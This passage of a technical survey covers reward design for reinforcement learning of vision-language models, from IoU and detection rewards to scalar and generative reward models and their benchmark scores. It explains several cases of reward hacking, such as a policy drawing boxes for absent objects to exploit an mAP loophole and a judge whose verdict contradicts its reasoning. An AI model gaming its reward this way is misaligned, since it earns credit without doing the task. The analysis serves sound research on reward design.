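A developer can use IoU as it stands or convert it into something coarser:

- A raw reward is the IoU itself. Shen and colleagues used this to train models to find the one object that a phrase describes.
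- A threshold reward gives 1 above an IoU of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*.
- A quantised reward might give 1 from 0.7 up, the IoU itself from 0.4 to 0.7, and 0 below that.
- A step scale might give a tenth of a point for each of the thresholds 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95 that the box reaches. COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, uses these ten thresholds in its main detection score.

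The table applies each of them to a group of four responses. Three have boxes that are 5, 20 and 50 pixels too far to the right, and the fourth misses the object. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Response | Raw IoU | Threshold | Quantised | Step scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels off | 0.95 (+0.99) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.86) | 1.0 (+1.31) |
| 20 pixels off | 0.82 (+0.62) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.86) | 0.7 (+0.53) |
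| 50 pixels off | 0.60 (+0.02) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.60 (−0.12) | 0.3 (−0.53) |
| Miss | 0 (−1.63) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.59) | 0 (−1.31) |

All four rewards discourage the miss, but they differ on the rough box (50 pixels off). The threshold reinforces it as strongly as the nearly perfect box, so the policy learns to find the right object but not to box it tightly. The raw reward barely reinforces or discourages the rough box. The step scale discourages it and gives the tightest box more than twice the advantage of the next tightest. The quantised reward discourages it slightly and scores all boxes that reach 0.7 the same.

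Once the policy finds the object every time, every response gets 1 and a threshold reward provides no further training signal. If the reward is the raw IoU, GRPO can magnify even the difference between 0.94 and 0.95, although annotators don't place edges that precisely. A quantised reward gives such boxes the same score.

The same ratio can score a set of labels. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* divides the number of labels that the response and the reference share by the number of different labels across both. If an image shows a dog and a bicycle, the answer "dog" gets 1/2 and "dog, car" gets 1/3. A list of ten labels that includes both correct ones gets only 2/10, because the extra labels lower the score. When each image has a single correct label, such as a species of flower, Liu and colleagues give 1 for the right class and 0 for any other.

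### The detection reward in Visual-RFT

Detection asks for every object of a given category, so the rule has to compare two lists of boxes. In Visual-RFT, Liu and colleagues ask the policy to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each box, and to answer "No Objects" if the category is absent. The code scores a response with boxes in these steps:

1. It sorts the boxes by confidence and matches them with the reference boxes.
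2. It sets a box's IoU to 0 if the box has no match or if the overlap is below a threshold. In the November 2026 version the threshold is 0.5.
3. It gives each box a confidence score $r_i$. A matched box with confidence $c$ gets $c$, and an unmatched one gets $1 - c$.
4. It averages the IoUs and the confidence scores over the $n$ boxes in the response, and adds the format reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IoU}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + R_{\text{format}}$$

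The confidence score pushes the policy towards stating 0 or 1. If a box has a 70% chance of matching, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ on average, while a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.70. The policy therefore scores best by stating 1 for any box that is more likely to match than not, and 0 for the rest. A squared-error score, $1 - (c - h)^2$ with $h = 1$ for a match and 0 otherwise, would make 0.7 the best answer for this box.

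The averages create a bigger problem because they include only the boxes that the policy drew. Suppose an image shows three dogs, and one response reports a single dog with an IoU of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95. With a format reward of 1, it scores 0.9 + 0.95 + 1 = 2.85. Another response finds all three dogs, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the same confidence for each. Its mean IoU is 0.77, so it scores 2.72. If half the group gives the first response and half gives the second, the incomplete response gets an advantage of +1 and the complete one gets −1.

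Under this formula, another box raises the score only if its IoU and confidence score together exceed the current average. This discourages false boxes, but also true boxes around objects that are hard to outline. The calculation follows the published equations, but the released code could average differently. Dividing by the number of predicted boxes or reference boxes, whichever is larger, would fix the problem, since the single-dog response would then score 1.62.

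Detection still improved a lot in Liu and colleagues' experiments, possibly because their test categories included stop signs, beds and toilets, which often appear only once in a photograph.

### Missed objects and surplus boxes

Rewarding recall, the share of objects found, penalizes missed objects. Zhan and colleagues (2026) combine a recall reward with a precision reward for the quality of the boxes. Their *Vision-R1* is separate from the mathematics project of the same name by Huang and colleagues. In the three-dog example, recall is 1/3 for the single box and 1 for the complete answer. Adding recall to the Visual-RFT reward with a weight of 1 would give scores of 3.18 and 3.72, so the complete answer would score higher.

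Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 49,000 localisation examples, including 30,000 detection tasks from COCO. Average recall rose from 29.8 to 36.7, and mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detection, rose from 17.7 to 26.6. mAP is based on the share of predicted boxes that are correct, measured as boxes are added in order of confidence to cover more of the objects, then averaged over categories and IoU thresholds. Both false boxes and missed objects should lower it.

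Shen and colleagues used mAP as the reward for detection. In the three-dog example, with the better boxes ranked first, mAP is about 0.30 for the single box and 0.63 for the complete answer, so it does not favour short answers. But the reward had a loophole, because the official COCO code ignores any category that is absent from the image's reference labels. Each training prompt listed one to three descriptions of absent objects along with the real ones, and the reward did not penalize boxes drawn for the absent objects. The policy learned to draw boxes for everything on the list, often several times.

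To close the loophole, they multiplied the reward by a penalty factor:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right) \cdot \mathrm{mAP}$$

Here $L_{\text{gt}}$ is the number of reference boxes and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number in the response. If the image has two objects and the response has ten boxes, the mAP is multiplied by 1/5. If the response has too few boxes, the factor is 1, but the missed objects lower the mAP itself.

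They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without this factor. The last column of the table below is for OVDEval, a detection benchmark with more demanding descriptions, such as celebrity names and relations between objects.

| Reward in training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| Average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
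| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| mAP with penalty factor | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Without the penalty factor, training made the model worse. Adding the factor gained 9.3 points on COCO, while replacing the single loose threshold with mAP gained only 0.4. Shen and colleagues also noticed that, with the factor, the model began to identify in its reasoning traces which of the listed objects were present before drawing any boxes.

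The penalty factor may discourage the policy from predicting additional boxes. In the 32-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0, but recall rose only from 47.6 to 48.7. Shen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalty, because each additional box risks lowering the reward.

The reward can't make up for unsuitable training data. With the same rule, training on COCO's one-word categories lowered mAP on COCO from 14.2 to 12.6, whereas training on full-sentence descriptions from another dataset raised it to 21.1. The paper hypothesizes that a category like "car" gives the policy little to reason about.

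### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared their rewards with supervised fine-tuning on very small training sets. A "one-shot" set has one image per category. The classification scores are average accuracy over datasets of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. The LISA scores are mean IoU on questions that require some reasoning to identify the object, and the other scores are mAP. The figures are from November 2026.

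| Task | Model size | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, one-shot | 2B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| Classification, eight-shot | 2B | 56.0 | 60.3 | 85.1 |
| COCO, one-shot | 2B | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| COCO, four-shot | 2B | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| COCO, eight-shot | 2B | 19.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| Rare objects from LVIS, about ten-shot | 2B | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
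| LISA grounding | 2B | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| LISA grounding | 7B | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

The gains over the base model are 24.3 points in one-shot classification, 21.0 on four-shot COCO and 15.4 on LVIS, a dataset with many rare categories. The abstract wrongly presents these as gains over supervised fine-tuning. The gains over supervised fine-tuning are 28.6, 15.4 and 9.4 points, respectively.

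In one-shot classification, training on a single image of each of 196 types of car raised accuracy from 56.8% to 93.8%. This is surprising, because one image per type is hardly enough to learn to recognise them. Probably the base model could already identify many of the types, and training made it give the right name more reliably. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on cars to 30.0% but raised accuracy on aircraft from 45.9% to 65.3%.

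Small training sets are also a hard test for supervised fine-tuning. The COCO runs lasted 200 steps, and the one-shot set has eight images, so the supervised model had ample opportunity to memorise them. In an experiment on anime-style monsters in the first version of the paper, reinforcement learning's lead shrank from 35.0 points with four images per category to 12.1 points with sixteen. On COCO, though, supervised fine-tuning reached only 31.3 with sixteen images per category, compared with 46.8 for reinforcement learning.

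The lead over supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar categories is smaller in the newer version. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a 2B model on 65 COCO categories and tested it on 15 others. It scored 31.3, against 13.6 for supervised fine-tuning, a lead of 17.7 points. In November 2026, they used 48 training categories, with ten images for each, and 17 test categories. The scores were 27.9 and 16.7, a lead of 11.2 points. The two versions used different training and test sets, so the smaller lead is weak evidence about the method itself.

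Supervised fine-tuning may also suit coordinates poorly. Its loss depends on the probability of the exact digits in the reference, not on how far a wrong number would move the box. If the reference coordinate is 300, an IoU reward would score 301 above 900, but the fine-tuning loss would not.

Shen and colleagues used much larger training sets and still found that reinforcement learning outperformed supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3B model on the RefCOCO datasets to locate objects from short descriptions, which mostly mention position or appearance. On RefCOCO, 600 steps of reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 88.7% to 90.6%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 88.7%. On LISA-Grounding, where a question might require recognising which footballer is the goalkeeper, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 54.8%.

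Most of the improvement on LISA-Grounding came early. Accuracy reached 61.8% after 100 steps, while accuracy on RefCOCO hadn't changed. The policy may have learned to use the reasoning trace to work out which object each of the harder LISA-Grounding questions referred to. It can't have improved mainly by learning to draw better boxes, because that would have raised accuracy on RefCOCO too.

The results on OVDEval are more mixed than the averages suggest. Reinforcement learning raised the score for celebrities from 13.2 to 55.0, but supervised fine-tuning reached 50.4. Reinforcement learning had a bigger lead on descriptions of position (42.9 against 33.7), but both methods scored below the base model's 47.9. On relationships between objects, reinforcement learning raised the score from 13.1 to 21.5, while supervised fine-tuning made no difference.

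Zhan and colleagues tested their 7B model on 13 small detection datasets, after training that used data from the same collection. The average score rose from 37.0 to 46.0 with reinforcement learning and fell to 35.0 with supervised fine-tuning. About half of the gain came from one dataset, of mushrooms, where the score rose from 7.0 to 67.7. The other twelve gained 4.7 points on average. With a different base model that was already better at localisation, reinforcement learning scored only 1 point higher than supervised fine-tuning.

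Reinforcement learning also harmed other skills less than supervised fine-tuning did. Zhan and colleagues found that scores on four tests of general question answering about images changed by between −1.5 and +2.2 points after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 5.3 points on one of the tests and 4.1 on another.

### How strict to make the rule

Liu and colleagues varied the IoU threshold below which a box counts as unmatched on the eight-shot COCO task. The mAP was 45.1 with a threshold of 0.3, 47.4 with 0.5 and 43.6 with 0.7. A low threshold gives credit to poor boxes, while a high one gives many rough but useful boxes a score of zero, so the policy has less to learn from. All three results were well above the 30.2 from supervised fine-tuning.

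They also halved the weight of each part of the reward in turn. This lowered mAP from 47.4 to 44.0 for the IoU term, 45.0 for the confidence term, and 45.7 for the format term. The last drop is puzzling, since the format term should have no effect once the policy has learned the format. The term may have mattered in the first few steps, or the drop may be noise. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for their tool-use experiments. In the original results, their model scored slightly lower with four COCO images per category than with two (40.6 and 41.5), so differences of a point or two probably don't mean much.

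The right level of strictness depends on the policy. Zhan and colleagues designed a schedule that tightens the criteria partway through training, so that a policy that already earns high rewards has to draw better boxes to keep them. This helped a model that was already good at localisation. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was weaker, it did harm:

| Schedule | mAP | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.7 | 29.8 |
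| Stricter criteria from halfway | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Same criteria throughout | 26.6 | 36.7 |

The weaker model rarely reached an average precision and recall of 0.75, so most of its responses failed the stricter test, which probably left more groups with tied rewards. Tightening the criteria only after the policy meets the current ones would avoid this. Zhan and colleagues recommend leaving the criteria unchanged if the policy never meets them.

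### Rewards for points

A model that clicks a button or guides a robot's gripper needs to output a point. Any point on the button will do, so comparing the answer with one stored coordinate would penalise many correct responses. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PointRL*, keep the whole target region as the reference and score a point by its distance $d$ from the region:

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

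A point inside the region has $d = 0$ and scores 1. For most tasks $\sigma$ is 40 pixels, so a point 60 pixels outside scores 0.32 and one 100 pixels outside scores 0.04. Unlike IoU, the formula gives the nearer of two misses a higher score. Alone, it would give 0.99 to a point 5 pixels outside, so the rule caps the score of any outside point. The cap is 0.70 if the reference is a precise outline of the object, and lower if the reference is a box or a less reliable region. With a precise outline, every miss of up to about 34 pixels scores 0.70.

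When the instruction asks for several objects, the code pairs points with targets one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total score. It then computes

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S_{\text{pred}} + S_{\text{cov}}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, S_{\text{cov}}\, S_{\text{cnt}}\, S_{\text{dup}}$$

$S_{\text{pred}}$ is the total score divided by the number of points in the response, and $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the total divided by the number of targets. $S_{\text{cnt}}$ penalises a wrong count. It equals $e^{-3k/m}$ if the response is $k$ points short of $m$ targets, and $e^{-1.2k/m}$ if it has $k$ too many. $S_{\text{dup}}$ falls when points lie within 5 pixels of each other. For three targets and no duplicates, the formula gives:

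| Response | $S_{\text{pred}}$ | $S_{\text{cov}}$ | $S_{\text{cnt}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct point | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Two correct points | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Three correct points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three correct points and a distant stray | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Here the incomplete answer scores far below the complete one, and a missing point lowers the score about twice as much as a stray one. Other rules address specific shortcuts. Some instructions include a starting point, such as "the face of the person that the current point is on", and a policy can get partial credit by repeating it. If a response stays near the starting point and puts no point on the target, the rule caps its score at 0.25, then adds a small bonus for any progress towards the target. A response that violates a stated relation, such as "to the left of", gets 0.

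Su and colleagues built 1,647 training examples from existing boxes, outlines, points and labels. They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and tested them on PointArena's Point-Bench, where a response is correct only if every point lands on a target and the number of points is right. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 56.1% to 65.6%, passing the 63.8% scored by Molmo-72B, a much larger model known for pointing. Its biggest gain was in counting tasks, from 47.5% to 60.7%, and its smallest was in spatial relations, from 69.2% to 71.3%. The 2-billion-parameter model improved from 25.3% to 56.8%.

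The pattern fits a reward that puts so much weight on giving the right number of points. But Su and colleagues evaluated only one checkpoint per setting and compared the trained models only with their base models. The gains therefore reflect the whole training recipe, including the new data and the answer format, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement supervised fine-tuning on the same examples would have produced.

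### When extra terms get in the way

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) had trouble with an elaborate reward in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to correct its own boxes. The model predicts a box, sees it drawn in red on the image, and revises it, then does the same again. The early reward had six parts, for improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, with 15 adjustable parameters in total. Training was unstable, and they report that the parts partly cancelled each other out. Training became stable when they replaced this reward with the IoU of the last box plus 0.1 times the share of boxes the code could read.

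A reward for final IoU can conflict with a reward for improvement. Suppose one response draws three boxes, each with an IoU of 0.8, and another improves from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. The first response scores 0.1 higher on final IoU but 0.4 lower on a term equal to the total improvement. If the two terms have equal weight, the second response earns more reward, so the policy does better by starting with a bad box.

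Tripathy and Krishnan observed the instability in early experiments and didn't report a comparison of final scores, so it doesn't show that rewards with many parts generally fail. The PointRL reward has at least as many parts. One difference is that most of its terms score the final set of points, and a fully correct answer gets the maximum on all of those terms. Tripathy and Krishnan's early reward also scored how the policy reached its answer, and a policy can improve that score without giving a better answer.

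### More steps, worse boxes

The self-correction experiments also test whether more reasoning helps with a simple visual task. Tripathy and Krishnan first trained the model on supervised examples of corrections, then applied GRPO with the simple reward. They tested it on 505 descriptions of objects, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. The untrained model got 79.6% right with a single box.

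| Box used as the answer | After supervised training | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last, after two revisions | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Best of the three, chosen using the reference | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Revising the box made it worse on average. Training with GRPO reduced the decline from 15.6 points to 5.5, but no practical rule for when to stop revising did better than keeping the first box. In the untrained model, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy to 17.0%. On the easier two thirds of the examples, revision only made results worse. The apparent gain to 82.0% depends on using the reference to pick the best box, and the reference isn't available when the model is in use.

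These results concern repeated attempts, and a longer reasoning trace before a single box might have a different effect. The underlying problem was that the model couldn't tell which of its boxes was right. When Tripathy and Krishnan asked it whether a given box was correct, its confidence correlated with the truth at only about 0.22. Even for correct boxes, it gave "yes" an average probability of about 0.40. Drawing the reference box on the image for it to check barely helped.

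## Reward models learned from judgements

When a request has no reference answer for a rule to check against, people can usually still say which of two responses is better. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and gives its prediction either as a number (a scalar reward model) or as text (a generative reward model, or judge).

### Scalar reward models

*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a typical scalar reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the model's internal state after the last token of the response into a single score. It leaves the vision encoder unchanged and trains the rest on about 190,000 comparisons. Each comparison has a question, two responses and a label for the better one, and about 70% also have an image.

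The labels contain no scores, so training works from the difference between the two responses. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If the better response $y^+$ scores $r^+$ and the worse response $y^-$ scores $r^-$, the model's probability for the labelled preference is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

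$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

Suppose the better of two descriptions scores 2 and the worse scores 1. The modelled probability that the better one is preferred is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. If they are 4 and 1, it is 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude one minus the probability (0.27, 0.73 and 0.05 in these cases), so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates.

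Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the loss determines scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from one question to the next. Adding 10 to the scores of both responses to a question, for example, leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score, but it would matter to a developer who kept every response above a fixed score.

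*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the score into 21 dimensions, such as object location, counting and diagram reasoning. Its model, VL-MDR, picks the three dimensions most relevant to the question, scores the response from 0 to 1 on each, and takes a weighted average. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 give a reward of 0.71.

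VL-RewardBench has 1,250 examples covering general requests, hallucination and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair of responses right if it prefers the one that the benchmark marks as better, so guessing gives 50%. VL-MDR averaged 70.0% over the three categories after training on 200,000 pairs, while a single-score model trained on the same pairs averaged 60.9%. Part of the gain comes from labels that three larger models gave each training pair, dimension by dimension. Without those labels, the 21-score design got 65.9%.

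Most scalar models score one response at a time. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put all the candidate responses into one input and score them together. The loss is the negative logarithm of the best response's softmax probability, $e^{r_{\text{best}}} / \sum_i e^{r_i}$, which for two responses is the Bradley–Terry loss. The model reads from left to right, so each score can depend on earlier responses but not later ones, and the team shuffled the order during training. Joint scoring raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another.

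### Generative reward models

A judge typically receives the image, the question and two responses, compares the responses in writing, and then picks the better one. Some judges instead score a single response, for example against a rubric. The simplest training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

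The judge can work through the problem before it decides, and developers can read its comparison. In one published example, a judge misread a bar chart, looked again and corrected its calculation before choosing. But to use verdicts on pairs as rewards in GRPO, a developer has to convert them into numbers, for instance by scoring each response by the share of its group that it beats.

Having a reward model write a verdict doesn't by itself make it more accurate. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same image data, starting from the same base models. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model scored slightly higher at 4 billion parameters (61.2% against 60.5%) and the generative model at 8 billion (66.6% against 64.3%). Reinforcement learning has produced the larger gains for judges.

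### Training a judge with a rule

A judge model can be trained by reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward, because a labelled pair is a multiple-choice question with two options. The judge writes a comparison of the two and gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the labelled answer. The trained judge then supplies the reward for tasks that no rule can score.

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 200,000 labelled pairs. GPT-4o wrote a comparison for every pair, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these comparisons taught the model the format, and reinforcement learning then used only the pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong at least once.

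During training, the judge sometimes argued that response 2 was better and then answered 1. Exact match rewards this whenever the label happens to be 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second model to check whether the verdict agreed with the reasoning, and combined three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct, consistent and well-formatted output gets a reward of 2. A correct but inconsistent one gets 1.5, and a wrong one gets at most 0.5. If consistency were a separate term, the judge could get part of the reward for arguing coherently for the wrong response.

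R1-Reward scored 71.4% on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of about 5,000 pairs that also covers knowledge, safety and visual question answering. The best earlier score on the second benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was 71.9%. Taking the majority verdict of 15 samples raised R1-Reward's scores to 76.4% and 83.3%. At least one of the 15 verdicts was right for nearly every pair, but 15 random guesses would do equally well because there are only two possible verdicts. The finding therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the judge had the potential to classify every pair correctly.

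UnifiedReward-Think came from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that could already judge images, videos and text about them, and added reasoning in three stages:

- The model learned the format from 5,000 comparisons of generated images, written by GPT-4o.
- It then wrote its own comparisons for a pool of roughly 100,000 pairs, and the team fine-tuned it on those that reached the labelled answer.
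- GRPO used the pairs it had misjudged, with eight samples per pair and equal rewards for format and a correct label.

The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench after each stage.

| Stage | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| After learning the format | 76.0 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| After training on its own correct comparisons | 77.6 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
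| After GRPO | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |

Almost all of the gain is in detecting hallucination, where the judge can check each claim against the image in a written comparison. Its score for judging other models' reasoning improved by less than a point. GRPO without written reasoning reached only 67.4%, although that version also skipped the two earlier stages. The finished model still scored 71.3% when it gave its verdict immediately, so a developer can train the judge to reason and then avoid most of the extra computation when using it.

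Labelled pairs with images are scarce, while labelled pairs of text are plentiful. Wang, Huo and colleagues therefore taught their judge mostly from text. After a short supervised stage, it trained by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs, then on 20,000 pairs in which captions replaced the images, and finally on 20,000 pairs with the images themselves. Between the last two stages, they fine-tuned it to reproduce, from the image, the reasoning it had given from the caption. These are the VL-RewardBench results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

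| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |

The text stage and the supervised training before it together add 7.1 points. They add 12.7 points on general requests but only 4.8 on hallucination, which depends more on looking at the image. Even without the final stage, the judge outperforms one trained only on image pairs.

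### The limit set by the labels

The rule in these projects checks whether the model's output agrees with a label, which is itself a subjective judgement. About half of R1-Reward's pairs have human labels. Many of the rest come from datasets labelled by other models, so R1-Reward is partly trained to agree with older models.

Labelling mistakes, like wrong reference answers, do most harm when they are consistent. If annotators regularly prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the judge gets the highest reward by doing the same, and the labels in a benchmark with similar annotators will mark that preference as correct.

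Selecting difficult pairs also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and a model picks the truly better response 80% of the time. It disagrees with the label on 19% of all pairs because the model is wrong, and on another 4% because the label is wrong. If these pairs are selected as difficult, about 17% of them are mislabelled, more than three times the original share. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think both chose their reinforcement learning data in roughly this way.

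To train VL-MDR, Chen and colleagues collected 414,200 pairs from seven datasets and kept only those on which three large vision-language models agreed with one another and with the original label. This removed 22% of the pairs. Some of these had wrong labels, but others were probably hard for the three models, and VL-MDR was not trained on them.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model without preference labels. They took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, such as the colour of a fence, then trained a small linear layer on top of an unmodified vision-language model to score the original higher. They used labelled data only to choose which internal layer to read. Their 32-billion-parameter version got 81.0% on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, but 47.5% on general requests, slightly worse than guessing. Edited captions can train a reward model to detect false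 statements, but they contain no information about which of two accurate responses people would prefer.

### Accuracy on the benchmarks

The table below gives accuracies reported in 2026 papers. IXC-2.5-Reward is a scalar model trained on more than a million examples. A "prompted" judge is a general-purpose model simply instructed to compare two responses. VL-RewardBench figures are averages over its three categories.

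| Reward model | Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward, 7B | Scalar | 68.8 | 65.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, 7B | Scalar | 69.0 | 74.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | Scalar | 68.6 | 66.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | Scalar | 70.0 | 66.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| VL-MDR, 7B | Scalar, 21 dimensions | 71.8 | 69.0 | Chen and colleagues |
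| Joint scorer, 4B | Scalar, all responses together | 82.2 | 73.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 7B | Generative | 71.8 | 66.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| R1-Reward, 7B | Generative | 71.4 | 82.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| MSRL, 8B | Generative | 75.9 | 80.5* | Wang, Huo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 75.0 | 64.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompted | 68.6 | 78.2 | Yang and colleagues |
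| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 70.5 | 82.4 | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted | 73.4 | 91.1* | Wang, Huo and colleagues |

The starred figures are averages over four groups of categories. R1-Reward gets 80.0 on this measure instead of 82.2. The prompted judges all date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

The two benchmarks rank the models differently. GPT-5 is near the top on VL-RewardBench and last on Multimodal RewardBench. Scores also depend heavily on how a team runs the test. Skywork-VL-Reward's score on Multimodal RewardBench differs by 8.5 points between two papers, and three papers report 36.9%, 49.5% and 66.7% on VL-RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a prompted judge. Gaps of a few points between rows from different papers therefore mean little.

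Overall scores can also hide large differences between categories. On Multimodal RewardBench, VL-MDR beats IXC-2.5-Reward by 9 points on general correctness, 11 on knowledge and 15 on mathematics. Its overall lead is only 2.4 points, mainly because it scores 51.2% on safety, compared with 89.9% for IXC-2.5-Reward. Li, Fan and colleagues found that their own models' safety scores mostly reflected response length. With the same training method, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on safety and their 8-billion-parameter model 19%, because one favoured longer responses and the other shorter ones.

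### From accuracy to a better policy

GRPO needs a ranking of the whole group of responses, so 70% accuracy on pairs is less useful for it than the figure suggests. Yang and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the best of four responses to each of 240 questions, using rankings made by people. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Skywork-VL-Reward succeeded 52.9% of the time, IXC-2.5-Reward 55.0%, R1-Reward 58.8% and GPT-5 87.1%. The responses came from eight different models, and telling apart four samples from one policy is probably harder.

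Several experiments link a reward model's accuracy to the quality of the policy it trains. Chen and colleagues used seven reward models to label pairs of responses to the same questions, then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on each set of labels with DPO. The last three columns are scores on open-ended conversation about images.

| Labels from | VL-RewardBench accuracy | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench-Wilder |
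|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90.3 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 44.0 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 51.0 | 101.4 | 67.1 | 76.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.6 | 101.4 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 68.6 | 101.6 | 67.9 | 77.0 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 68.8 | 101.9 | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.8 | 101.8 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| VL-MDR | 71.8 | 101.9 | 68.3 | 77.9 |

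More accurate reward models tended to train better policies, but the differences were small. LLaVA-Critic does worse than guessing on VL-RewardBench, yet its labels produced 12.4 of the 13.4 points gained on WildVision. Benchmark pairs are probably much harder than typical training pairs, so a model that fails on them can still give mostly useful labels. Accuracy mattered more on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder, where LLaVA-Critic's labels produced a gain of 3.8 points and VL-MDR's labels produced a gain of 10.1.

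Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for mathematics, using a related preference loss. The model scored 69.2 on MathVista before this training. Training with labels from reward models with 49.5%, 55.6% and 69.0% accuracy on VL-RewardBench raised the score to 71.2, 71.8 and 73.5, respectively.

Yang and colleagues ran the comparison closest to GRPO training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four responses per prompt. Training with the joint scorer raised the policy's win rate on WildVision from 54.6% to 60.2%. Training with a scorer that rated one response at a time raised it to only 55.8%, the best result from several configurations. Reward on held-out prompts rose steadily during training with the joint scorer but stayed flat with the other. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to direct comparison between responses. However,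 the joint design was also more accurate on benchmarks with this base model, so the experiment can't show whether direct comparison or greater accuracy caused the difference.

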